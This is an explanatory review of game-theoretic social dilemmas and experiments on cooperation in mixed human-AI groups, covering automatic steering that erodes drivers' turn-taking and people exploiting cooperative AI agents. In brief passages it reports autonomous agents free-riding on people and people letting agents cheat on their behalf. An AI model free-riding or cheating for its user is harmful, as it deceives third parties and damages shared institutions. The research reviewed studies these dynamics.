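# Free-riding, defection and institutional collapse when autonomous agents act alongside people

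## The games and terms behind free-riding, defection and institutional collapse

Free-riding, defection and institutional collapse are three ways cooperation in a group can fail. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have long studied them in groups of people only, such as taxpayers, fishing fleets and students in a laboratory. Many groups now also include autonomous agents, meaning software that chooses actions without a person approving each one. Some follow a single fixed rule, while others are language models (programs that generate text) with tools that let them act. A hybrid system is a group in which people and autonomous agents make choices that affect one another.

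Research on these failures usually starts from the social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. David Hume described an example around 1740, in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. He observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher formulated the two-person case mathematically at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and most later work builds on a few small games of that type.

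### The prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken

In both games, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff).

A prisoner's dilemma is any game of this form in which T > R > P > S. The numbers below are illustrative, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

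| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other does, so game theorists say that it dominates. Two players who reason this way get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs to reach this conclusion.

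Chicken swaps the two lowest payoffs, so that T > R > S > P. Two drivers drive toward each other on a one-lane road. Pulling over counts as cooperating and driving straight on as defecting.

| Chicken | Other pulls over | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| Drive on | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, the worst outcome is the collision that follows when both players defect. The best reply to a defector is therefore to cooperate, so neither choice dominates, as *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) concludes. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) distinguishes chicken from the prisoner's dilemma by the reasons a player has to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma these are greed (the chance to exploit a cooperator) and fear (the risk of being exploited), while in chicken the only reason is greed.

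Chicken has two stable outcomes in which one driver yields, and each driver prefers the one in which the other does. In a third equilibrium, which *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network* (2007) describes for the same game under the name hawk–dove, both players choose at random. With the payoffs above, each driver would drive on half the time, they would collide in a quarter of their meetings, and each would average 2.5. If they meet repeatedly and take turns yielding, both average 3.5, which is more than the 3 they would get if both always yielded. Turn-taking is one form of reciprocity, the returning of cooperation for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, taking turns is worse than steady mutual cooperation, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3.

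### The public goods game

For groups larger than two the standard tool is the public goods game. Each of n players starts with an endowment e and puts some amount c into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor m and divides the result equally among all players, whoever contributed. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the payoff of player i in a form equivalent to this:

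payoff of i = (e − cᵢ) + (m / n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ), with 1 < m < n

Each token contributed makes the group richer because m is greater than 1, but the contributor gets back less than they gave because m is smaller than n.

Four players each start with 20 tokens. Contributions to a shared pool are multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If all four contribute everything, the pool of 80 becomes 128 and each player ends with 32. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the pool of 60 becomes 96 and each player receives 24. The player who contributed nothing also keeps the original 20 tokens and ends with 44. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

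| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Whatever the others do, a player who contributes ends with 12 fewer tokens than by withholding, while the other three gain 8 each. Withholding is therefore the dominant strategy, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma. The few who keep a public good going can also end up worse off than if nobody had contributed. In the table, when only two players contribute, they end with 16 tokens each instead of 20.

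Real public goods are seldom this regular. A person may have good reason to avoid paying for a police force that millions already fund, and equally good reason to join a neighbourhood patrol where no police exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that a free-rider problem can exist even when defection is not the dominant strategy. When people do better by contributing if few others do, and by withholding if most others do, the situation is closer to a many-player game of chicken.

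### Telling the three failures apart

Defection means choosing the selfish action in a social dilemma. The term describes a single choice and applies to games with any number of players from two up.

Free-riding means taking a share of a jointly produced good while contributing little or nothing to it. Players can therefore defect without free-riding. In the bottom row of the table, all four players defect, but none of them is free-riding because nobody has produced anything. The driver who forces another off the road has also defected, but does not draw on a common pool.

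Researchers do not all use "free rider" in the same way. The philosopher Philip Pettit separated free riders from "foul dealers", who gain by hurting others, like a job applicant who lies on the form while the rivals tell the truth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a free rider's defection does not by itself harm those who cooperate. The public goods game fits this badly, since one player who withholds lowers the other three players' payoffs from 32 to 24 each, but experimenters still call that player a free rider. Experimenters also define the term differently from one another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count anyone who contributes a quarter of the endowment or less, while other researchers count only people who give nothing no matter what the others give, so the share of free riders may not be comparable across experiments.

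An institution is a shared set of rules and the means by which members monitor and enforce them. Institutional collapse is the point at which members stop following or enforcing those rules, so the rules no longer affect how they act. For example, farmers might share an irrigation canal under a rota, with a warden who checks the gates. A farmer who takes water without helping to clear the canal is free-riding, but the institution may still be working well, with the others keeping to the rota, the warden still checking the gates, and the free-rider perhaps paying a fine.

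An institution can also collapse without anyone intending to break its rules. Suppose the canal is rerouted, and half the farmers read the old rota one way and half the other. Everyone takes the water they believe is theirs, and the canal runs dry. The warden cannot tell whom to fine and gives up, and soon nobody consults the rota. The rota failed because of poor information, even though no farmer meant to take more than a fair share. Software can similarly overload a rule or make it ambiguous without being designed to break it.

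The word "antisocial", when applied to an agent or its conduct, describes an effect on joint welfare, not a motive. A program that contributes nothing leaves the four-player group 12 tokens worse off whether its designer intended that, overlooked it or made an error in the code. An agent's outward similarity to a person is also weak evidence about its internal processes. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) caution in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that a person and an AI system can behave identically through quite different processes.

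### Why cooperation unravels among willing cooperators

In repeated public goods experiments, people tend to contribute a fair amount at first and then less and less. In a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni, contributions recovered when he restarted the game. This counts against the explanation that contributions fall because people gradually learn that withholding earns them more, since people who had learned this should have kept withholding after the restart.

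Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, looked for the cause in how people want to respond to others' contributions. They used the game worked through above, with 140 students in Zurich. In one part of the experiment, each student filled in a schedule stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens. The schedule set the real-money contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group. In the other part, the same students played ten rounds, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups each time. Before learning each round's result, the students stated how much they expected the others to give.

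According to the schedules, 55 percent of the students were conditional cooperators, people who cooperate only if others do. Another 23 percent were free riders, who would never give anything. A further 12 percent raised their contributions along with the others' up to a point and then lowered them, and the rest fit no type. Contributions fell in all six sessions, by about 0.64 tokens a round.

It would be natural to blame the 23 percent. Yet the decline does not depend on them, because most conditional cooperators match others only in part. The average schedule in the experiment was:

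own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

If a group with no free riders starts at the students' initial average of 8 tokens, and everyone follows this rule while expecting the others to repeat their last contribution, the average drops to 4.4 in the next round, then to 2.8, then to 2.1, and settles near 1.7. The actual decline was slower because the students only partly adjusted their expectations to what they had just seen. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, contributions held steady when players gave exactly what they expected others to give, but fell much as they had in the laboratory when players followed the students' actual contribution schedules. Free riders sped up the decline, but it would have happened without them.

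The paper's abstract gives "universal free riding" as the eventual result, which goes somewhat beyond the ten rounds of data, since the fitted trend is still at about two tokens in the last round. The experiment was also designed to be unfavourable to cooperation, as the students were anonymous, could not talk and could not build a reputation. The mechanism is still plausible well outside the laboratory, and it suggests how a single agent could do damage out of proportion to its own share. If a program that gives nothing replaces one of four members who have each been giving 8 tokens, the remaining three each see an average contribution of 5.3 from the others. Under the schedule above, they would each give 3.2 tokens in the next round instead of 4.4. This assumes that people respond to a machine's contribution as they would to a person's, which is an empirical question.

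Two people can often hold each other to cooperation by answering defection with defection. In a larger group, retaliation also hurts the members who are still cooperating. Suppose one of the four players withholds everything and one of the three contributors retaliates by doing the same. The original free rider drops from 44 tokens to 36, but the two remaining contributors drop from 24 to 16, and to them the retaliation looks like more free-riding. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016), in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*, attribute the failure of reciprocity in groups to this difficulty of coordinating against free riders, which leaves some members worse off than others and discourages them from cooperating again. Many people also resent being taken for a sucker and will withhold for that reason even where contributing would earn them more.

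### Why enforcement is itself a public good

The obvious remedy is a sanction, a reward or punishment that one member gives another for their conduct. A sanction targets one person, so it avoids the harm that general retaliation does to other members, but the member who imposes it usually has to give something up to do so.

Suppose that a player can spend one token to remove three from another player, as in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment with language models. In the four-player game, the withholder with 44 tokens must lose more than 12 for contributing to have been the better choice, which takes five punishment tokens. A contributor who spends all five ends the round with 19, the lowest payoff in the group and less than anyone would have had if no one had contributed. If the punishment works and the withholder contributes in the next round, all three contributors rise from 24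 to 32, including the two who spent nothing on punishment.

Each contributor therefore wants the punishment to happen but wants someone else to spend the tokens on it. This makes deterrence a public good with its own free riders, a problem known as the second-order dilemma. In the group of four, a lone punisher recovers the five tokens within one round of restored cooperation, so the problem resembles chicken, in which someone should act but everyone would prefer that someone else did. The dilemma is more severe in a group of 40 with the same multiplier, where deterring one withholder takes seven tokens and each other member gains only 0.8 tokens a round from the restored contribution. The punisher would need nine rounds to break even, assuming the group lasted that long and the offender did not relapse.

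Punishing free-riders takes resources even when a group appoints an official to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes penalties as exchanging one free-rider problem for another, more tolerable one, because the group now spends resources on surveillance and punishment that it would not need if members contributed willingly. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities run shared resources, found that groups can monitor and sanction their own members, and that a workable way of doing so is one of the conditions of success. But an institution's enforcement can begin to fail while contributions are still high, if the members who used to check and reprimand others grow tired of doing it.

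### Where an agent enters the game

An autonomous agent can affect a group as a fellow player, as a person's delegate, or as an aid that changes the situation between people. Han and colleagues review evidence relevant to all three roles, and the risks differ considerably between them.

An agent that is a fellow player makes its own move and takes its own share of the result. It may free-ride on people, and people may exploit it. Experiments in the review found that people cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other people. However, a few agents that always cooperate have stabilised cooperation in experiments and mathematical models. Experiments in which every player is a language model should be treated separately, because they include no people whose responses could be measured.

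Under delegation, the agent chooses on a person's behalf and the person keeps the gains and losses. The number of players and the payoffs stay the same, but the person commits to a course of action in advance and has fewer chances to react angrily to others. This can help a group reach a common goal, but it can also make dishonesty easier. Han and colleagues report experiments in which people preferred to let an agent cheat for them without having to ask it outright.

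An aid changes the payoffs of people's choices, what they know, or whom they meet, but makes no move in the game and has no stake in it. A recommender system that suggests new contacts on a social network is one example. Small changes like these can turn one game into another. On the one-lane road, a device might make meeting head-on much less harmful, so that two drivers who both drive on receive 2.5 each instead of 0. Driving on then gives a higher payoff than pulling over whatever the other driver does, so chicken has become a prisoner's dilemma. Two drivers who follow that incentive get 2.5 each, whereas taking turns would have given them 3.5, even though the device has made collisions less harmful and neither driver has become more selfish.

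## Drivers with automatic steering stop taking turns

Safety equipment can change the payoffs when two drivers meet, much as the imagined device did on the one-lane road. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested how people respond. They recruited 300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in 150 pairs. Each person drove a robot car, about 65 millimetres long, over the internet and watched the road through its camera.

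The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each driver earned more by reaching the far end sooner. The bonus for a round started at $1.50 and fell by five cents a second, reaching zero after 30 seconds. A driver who crashed also got nothing. Drivers could avoid each other by moving off the road, but this cut their speed by 75 percent. Each pair played ten rounds together, so they had time to settle into taking turns.

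Every pair drove with one of four systems:

- Manual control: the car gave a warning when it came near an obstacle, and the driver did the rest.
- Automatic braking: the car gave the warning and stopped once, after which the driver had to decide what to do.
- Automatic steering: the car gave the warning and, if the driver still went straight on, swerved off the road by itself at the last moment.
- Braking and steering together: the car stopped once, and if the driver pressed on, it slowed by 75 percent and swerved by itself.

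Both drivers in a pair had the same system and knew it. Half the pairs could also send each other two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which appeared only while the sender's car was in the other driver's view. Fifteen pairs played under each of the eight combinations. Another 30 pairs played a version in which the automatic steering switched on or off halfway through.

### What the drivers did

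In the table below, a driver "gave way" if they left the road while the other went straight. Shirado and colleagues called giving way reciprocal when the two drivers alternated, either every round or every two rounds. The percentages are shares of all rounds.

| System | One driver gave way, no messages | Reciprocal turns, no messages | Reciprocal turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
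| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The 30 pairs with automatic steering alone played 300 rounds and never took turns. Manual drivers without messages alternated in 5.3 percent of rounds, but this is no evidence that they were taking turns. If they had given way at random, at the rate of 34.6 percent, about one round in ten would have alternated by chance. The clear evidence of reciprocity comes from the pairs who could send messages.

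To take turns, one driver has to give way first, and the other has to return the favour in the next round. Shirado and colleagues found that giving way was more likely to succeed when a driver swerved slowly and at a distance, because the other driver then had time to see it and go straight. Drivers were more likely to return the favour when the two had exchanged messages.

Automatic steering interfered with both. Drivers who had it sped up, and in about 96 percent of cases they had not swerved by the time the warning came. Even when one of them gave way before the warning, it was usually too late for the other to make use of it. Drivers sent at least one message 42.3 percent of the time with manual control but only 15.3 percent with automatic steering, and many of those messages came after the cars had passed. In just 5.3 percent of cases, a driver with automatic steering sent a message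 that the other received. Automatic braking, by contrast, slowed the cars, which gave drivers more time to work out who should go first.

The researchers also found much more selfish driving with automatic steering. For each round, they calculated how fast a driver advanced toward the goal and how much that driver helped or hindered the other's progress. They counted driving as purely self-interested when it had almost no effect on the other driver's progress. This was the case 13.6 percent of the time with manual control and 79.3 percent with automatic steering.

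This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers counted an automatic swerve as giving the other driver nothing, because nobody intended it, so a driver who left the swerving to the car usually scored as self-interested. Without messages, drivers left it to the car 88.3 percent of the time and scored as self-interested 88.0 percent of the time. With messages, the two figures were 71.0 and 70.7 percent. The measure therefore adds little to the fact that drivers let the car steer, and it doesn't show whether they cared less about the other person.

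### Did chicken become a prisoner's dilemma?

Shirado and colleagues describe the game with three quantities. A driver who stays on the road the whole way while the other moves aside earns b. Swerving by hand costs c, which is less than b. If both drivers go straight and their cars swerve automatically, each loses c*. The payoffs to one driver are then:

| | Other goes straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
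| Go straight | 0 with manual control, b − c* with automatic steering | b |
| Swerve | b − c | b − c |

With manual control, this is the usual game of chicken, except that the reward R equals the sucker's payoff S, because a driver who swerves gets b − c whatever the other driver does.

The researchers argue that automatic steering turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma when c* is no larger than c. They are right that going straight is then at least as good as swerving, whatever the other driver does. Swerving pays b − c in either case, while going straight pays b if the other driver swerves and b − c* if the other driver goes straight.

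But in a prisoner's dilemma, two players who defect must also do worse than two who cooperate. Here two drivers who go straight get b − c* each, and two who swerve get b − c each, so defecting together is at least as good as cooperating. A prisoner's dilemma requires the payoff for mutual defection to lie between R and S, which no value of c* can achieve here because R and S are equal. The device at the end of the previous section did put that payoff between R and S, because R was 3 and S was 2.

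Drivers with automatic steering could still lose the gains from taking turns. A driver who alternates gets b in one round and b − c in the next, an average of b − c/2. Alternating is better than going straight together only if c* is more than c/2. The table shows this comparison for b = 10 and c = 4.

| Cost of an automatic swerve (c*) | Both go straight | Both swerve | Taking turns, average | Best reply to a driver who goes straight |
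|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 0 | 6 | 8 | Swerve |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Swerve |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 | Go straight |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 | Go straight |

When c* is 3, the drivers still face a social dilemma. Each does better by going straight in any single round, but they end up with 7 instead of the 8 they would get by taking turns. When c* is 1, there is no dilemma, because going straight is best for each driver and for the pair.

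The earnings suggest that the experiment was closer to the last row. Drivers with automatic steering reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner than manual drivers on average, which was worth 12.5 cents a round. They earned more than drivers in any other condition, and more than even the drivers who had managed to take turns. This would mean that c* was less than c/2 if everything else were equal, but the drivers with automatic steering also drove faster. Two of them might have earned still more by driving fast and taking turns, but no pair tried it.

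### A lost norm and higher earnings

Automatic steering helped these drivers earn more and crash less. Among pairs with messages, the average driver earned $0.654 a round with automatic steering and $0.558 with manual control. Manual pairs without messages crashed in 10.7 percent of rounds, and automatic steering significantly reduced crashes. On a real road, where a crash can kill people, that reduction alone could justify the system. The drivers did lose a norm of taking turns, but it is fair to ask why that loss matters when automatic steering now serves the same purpose better.

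Shirado and colleagues answer partly by saying that manual drivers in effect paid a 14.7 percent "surcharge" for the chance to reciprocate, which is the gap between the two earnings figures as a share of the higher one. But the researchers assigned drivers to the systems at random, so nobody chose to give up the money, and the gap does not show that drivers valued reciprocity that highly. The survey after the game is better evidence that they valued it somewhat. Drivers were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of their own earnings, and higher earnings made them more satisfied only with themselves.

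A better reply comes from the pairs with both braking and steering. By design, an automatic swerve cost these drivers more than swerving by hand, as in the row of the table where c* is 6, so taking turns gave the highest payoff. The drivers seem to have understood this, because one of them often gave way by hand. Yet reciprocal turns stayed at 5.3 percent even with messages, compared with 24.7 percent under manual control and 32.0 percent with braking alone. Drivers sent messages only 17.7 percent of the time.

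Shirado and colleagues conclude that changed payoffs cannot fully explain why drivers stop taking turns. They suggest that automatic steering also removes drivers' sense that they share a problem. Two drivers who might crash have a reason to pay attention to each other, but once the cars prevent the crash, each can treat the other as an obstacle.

However, the combined system also changed the payoffs. Their order stayed the same as in ordinary chicken, but the worst outcome became much less bad. With the numbers above, two drivers who both go straight get 4 each instead of 0. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each would go straight 67 percent of the time instead of 40 percent. Some of the failure to coordinate could therefore come from ordinary incentives. Even so, taking turns was worth as much as before, 8 compared with 6 for both swerving, and the drivers didn't do it. The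 difference between the combined system and manual control is also small in absolute terms, at 8 rounds out of 150 with the combined system and 37 with manual control, from 15 pairs each.

### After the automatic steering was gone

If drivers had been responding only to the payoffs, they should have given way more once the automatic steering was off. The researchers tested this with 15 pairs who drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. All the drivers could send messages and were told about the change. Without the steering, they did not give way significantly more often than the researchers would have expected if it had stayed on (P = 0.826). Their speed, the timing of their swerves and their use of messages did not change significantly either. In another 15 pairs, the steering came on halfway through instead, and those drivers immediately gave way less, drove faster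 and wrote less.

The habit of taking turns therefore seems easier to lose than to regain, but the evidence is thin. It rests on 75 rounds of driving after the automatic steering was switched off, and a recovery could have begun without being detected. Five rounds may also be too few for two people to build a new understanding. After five rounds of seeing the other car come straight at them, each driver may have expected it to keep doing so and swerved to be safe, without having become more selfish.

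Everyone in the experiment kept the same partner throughout, so nobody knows whether a driver would carry the habit over to a stranger. Both drivers in a pair gained money from automatic steering, but if the habit does carry over, some of the harm would fall on people who never had the system, because they would meet drivers less willing to give way.

### The same game with virtual cars

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, ran the game with 120 pairs, half driving robot cars and half driving virtual cars in a computer-generated copy of the track. The virtual-car sessions are new, but some of the robot-car sessions may be the same ones reported in 2023, because the results nearly match and the researchers cite a study plan they registered in 2022.

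With virtual cars and manual control, drivers took turns in 15.3 percent of rounds without messages and 17.3 percent with them, a much smaller difference than with the robot cars. With automatic steering, turn-taking again fell to zero in every condition, and drivers again earned more. Based on a regression, a driver with a virtual car and no messages earned an estimated total of about $5.12 with manual control and $6.35 with automatic steering.

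The drivers' comments fit the idea that those with automatic steering had stopped thinking about each other. One of them wrote that "the most important thing was to accelerate to the limit." Several manual drivers used the word "we", and one explained that the two of them had traded "go aheads" to raise both their bonuses.

This makes it unlikely that the 2023 result depended on the physical cars. However, the same research group used the same game, so this is not an independent replication. Their main regression also treats all 1,200 rounds as separate observations, although ten rounds by the same two people are closely related, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Other researchers can check the earlier work because the group published the data from all 150 original sessions as *Chicken game with safety assistance* (2023).

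### Supporting a decision and replacing it

Shirado and colleagues argue that automatic braking helps drivers cooperate because it supports their decisions, while automatic steering stops them cooperating because it replaces those decisions. After an automatic stop, a driver facing another car still has to work out who should move aside and has more time to do it, but a driver whose car will swerve by itself doesn't have to make that decision. Automatic steering is close to delegation in the sense used earlier.

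The distinction is plausible, but the experiment tested only one device of each kind, and the two differed in other ways. Braking slowed the cars, while steering led drivers to speed up and also changed the payoffs. A steering system that waited for the driver's approval would be a better test, because it would keep the manoeuvre but leave the decision to the driver. Braking also did not significantly reduce crashes, its effect on reciprocal turns without messages was not statistically significant, and it made drivers arrive later.

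Later experiments suggest that even an aid that leaves every decision to people can weaken cooperation. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, used the four-player public goods game worked through earlier and compared two groups of participants who were not allowed to consult AI. One group knew that nobody else could use it either, while the other knew that some members might. Average contributions were 9.53 tokens in the first group and 7.39 in the second, a drop of 22 percent. (The paper's figure of 29 percent expresses the same gap as a share of the lower number.)

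The share of conditional cooperators was about the same in both groups, so people were about as willing to match what others gave. But they felt more distant from members who might use AI, and they thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. The drop does not contradict the driving results, because these participants played only once and had no AI themselves, whereas both drivers in a pair had the same system and met ten times. It does mean that keeping people in charge of the decision is not enough to protect cooperation if the tools involved lead them to expect less of one another.

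Atella-Suri and Kube also describe two experiments from 2025 that fit the distinction better. Shen and colleagues let one side consult a chatbot in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma. Overall cooperation did not change significantly, although players without the chatbot saw those who had it as more competitive and less warm. Dvorak and colleagues had AI make one player's decision, and trust and cooperation fell when the other player knew about it.

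There are two proposals for addressing the loss of turn-taking. In a 2025 talk, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado said that drivers coordinate well with their machines but no longer want to coordinate with each other at all. He argued for building AI around the relationships between people instead of around each user. The other proposal is to teach machines social norms. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) studies encounters between vehicles and pedestrians. They coordinate well when whoever has the advantage in position and speed goes first and the other yields. Such a norm can prevent collisions without turn-taking, but it can favor one side. When neither side had the advantage, the vehicle was still more likely to go first, because the pedestrian had more to lose in a collision.

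## People exploit machines they expect to cooperate

The drivers in the previous section's experiments were all people, even when their cars steered themselves. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) opens with a driver in heavy traffic who sees a self-driving car with nobody inside waiting to join from a side road, and has to decide whether to let it in. Earlier studies had found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a difference that psychologists now call the machine penalty. The researchers wanted to know whether this happens because people expect machines to behave selfishly, or because they take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate.

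### Equal trust, unequal repayment

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with almost 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played one game once, against either an anonymous person or an AI agent, and knew which it was. The agent's choices copied how people play these games. In the one-shot games, participants also predicted what the other player would do.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. In the stag hunt, two players who cooperate get 100 points each, a player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

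| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The clearest evidence comes from the second players in the trust game, who chose after the first player had already cooperated and so had no reason to be suspicious. A quarter of them took the 100 points when the first player was a person, compared with two-thirds when it was an AI agent.

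The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are less certain. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and got P values of 0.028 and 0.025. Two-sided tests would give about 0.055 and 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The finding that people trusted both kinds of partner equally is also uncertain, because with about 100 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference as large as the seven-point gap in the prisoner's dilemma.

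The stag hunt tested whether people simply like to beat machines. A player who expects the other to cooperate can finish 50 points ahead of them by defecting, but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. Few people did this, whether their partner was a human or an AI. They cooperated less with AI than with humans mainly where they could earn more by defecting.

In the trust game, however, the first player may cooperate purely out of self-interest, hoping for 70 points instead of 30, so the second player may feel no debt. For the ninth experiment, the researchers designed a three-decision game in which the middle player risks losing everything by cooperating and can gain nothing extra from it. Among people who received this favour, 43 percent returned it when it came from a person and 22 percent when it came from an AI agent. Those who exploited the agent reported feeling much less guilty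 than those who exploited a person.

People might excuse exploiting a program on the grounds that nobody loses when it earns fewer points. In four of the experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the agent was earning money for an institution. People still exploited it in the trust game. In the game of chicken they cooperated more than before, which the researchers attribute partly to general caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also acknowledge that taking money from an institution differs from taking it from a particular person.

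### A program that earns money for a person

*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played the prisoner's dilemma against either people or a program. The program acted as a person would and played on behalf of a human counterpart. Participants played both a one-shot game and a repeated game with a fixed end. The researchers also recorded participants' expectations, feelings and personal characteristics.

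Participants were as likely to cooperate with the program as with a person in the one-shot games, but less likely to do so in the repeated games. To find out why, the researchers counted a participant as exploiting their partner if they defected while expecting the partner to cooperate. Participants who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit the program than a human partner, even though there was a person behind the program.

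These results only partly agree with those of Karpus and colleagues, who found a gap in one-shot games. The difference may have arisen because participants were reluctant to take money from the human beneficiary, even though a program was playing. But the beneficiary was also human in the repeated games, where the gap did appear, so something about repetition must have mattered too.

The most obvious candidate is retaliation. Suppose two players play six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. One player cooperates until the other defects, then either defects for the rest of the game or keeps cooperating.

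| The other player's plan | Against a partner who retaliates | Against a partner who never does |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for five rounds, then defect | 20 | 20 |
| Defect in all six rounds | 15 | 30 |

Someone who is 90 percent sure their partner will retaliate can expect 16.5 points from defecting throughout, and does better by waiting until the last round to defect. Someone who is only 60 percent sure can expect 21 points from defecting throughout, and does better by defecting from the start. The two plans have the same expected score when the chance of retaliation is two-thirds. Yet both people would say they expect their partner to cooperate in the first round.

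People could therefore exploit a program more than a person in a repeated game because they think it is less likely to retaliate, even if they expect the same first move from both. This would also explain why the gap in exploitation was missing from the one-shot games, where nobody can retaliate. Researchers could test this conjecture directly by telling participants how the program responds to defection and seeing whether the gap closes.

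### Distrust, retaliation and guilt

Some experiments do find distrust. In the experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), mentioned in the previous section, people trusted and cooperated less when AI made their partner's decision. According to Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, more than 3,000 people took part, and they expected the AI, a version of ChatGPT, to be selfish. But it usually chose what was best for both players.

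Their stag hunt is especially informative because nobody can profit by defecting against a cooperative partner in that game, so a wish to exploit the partner cannot explain why people play it safe. Petrova reports that people facing ChatGPT were more likely to play it safe because they assumed it would not cooperate. In the experiment by Karpus and colleagues, people facing an AI agent were not significantly more likely to play it safe. Those participants knew that the agent's developers wanted it to reason like a person, which may have reassured them, whereas people facing ChatGPT may already have had opinions about it.

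The table sets out what each of these designs can say about the three main explanations for the machine penalty.

| Design | Distrust | No fear of retaliation | Less guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player (Karpus and colleagues) | Ruled out, because the partner has already cooperated | Ruled out, because the game is over | Possible |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma (Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues) | Not the whole explanation, because people defected while expecting cooperation | Possible | Possible |
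| One-shot stag hunt (Dvorak and colleagues) | Supported | Ruled out, because the players never meet again | Unlikely, because defecting against a cooperator doesn't pay |

Guilt is the one explanation that the trust game did not rule out, but the direct evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Participants reported their feelings after choosing, so some may have felt little guilt because they had already justified their choice. The comparison also involves different kinds of people. In the three-decision game, 28 of 49 people exploited a human partner and 40 of 51 exploited the AI agent. Those who exploited the AI agent therefore probably included some people who would have been too uncomfortable to exploit a person, as well as those who would exploit anyone.

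Karpus and colleagues suggest another explanation that has little to do with feelings. When a person cooperates, others may think that person has given up a possible gain and is owed something in return. They may think a program only does what its designers set it to do and has sacrificed nothing. None of these experiments distinguishes this explanation from people feeling less guilt toward machines, since both predict that people will take the money in the trust game.

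### No gap in Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions, set the payments at a similar value and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the two games in the earlier study. The Americans had cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

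This went against the prediction the researchers registered before collecting the data, which was that people in Japan would also exploit AI agents, though possibly less than Americans do. Afterwards, Americans felt bad about exploiting people but not machines, while Japanese participants felt much the same about both. This fits the guilt explanation, although a pattern across two countries cannot show that guilt caused the difference in behaviour.

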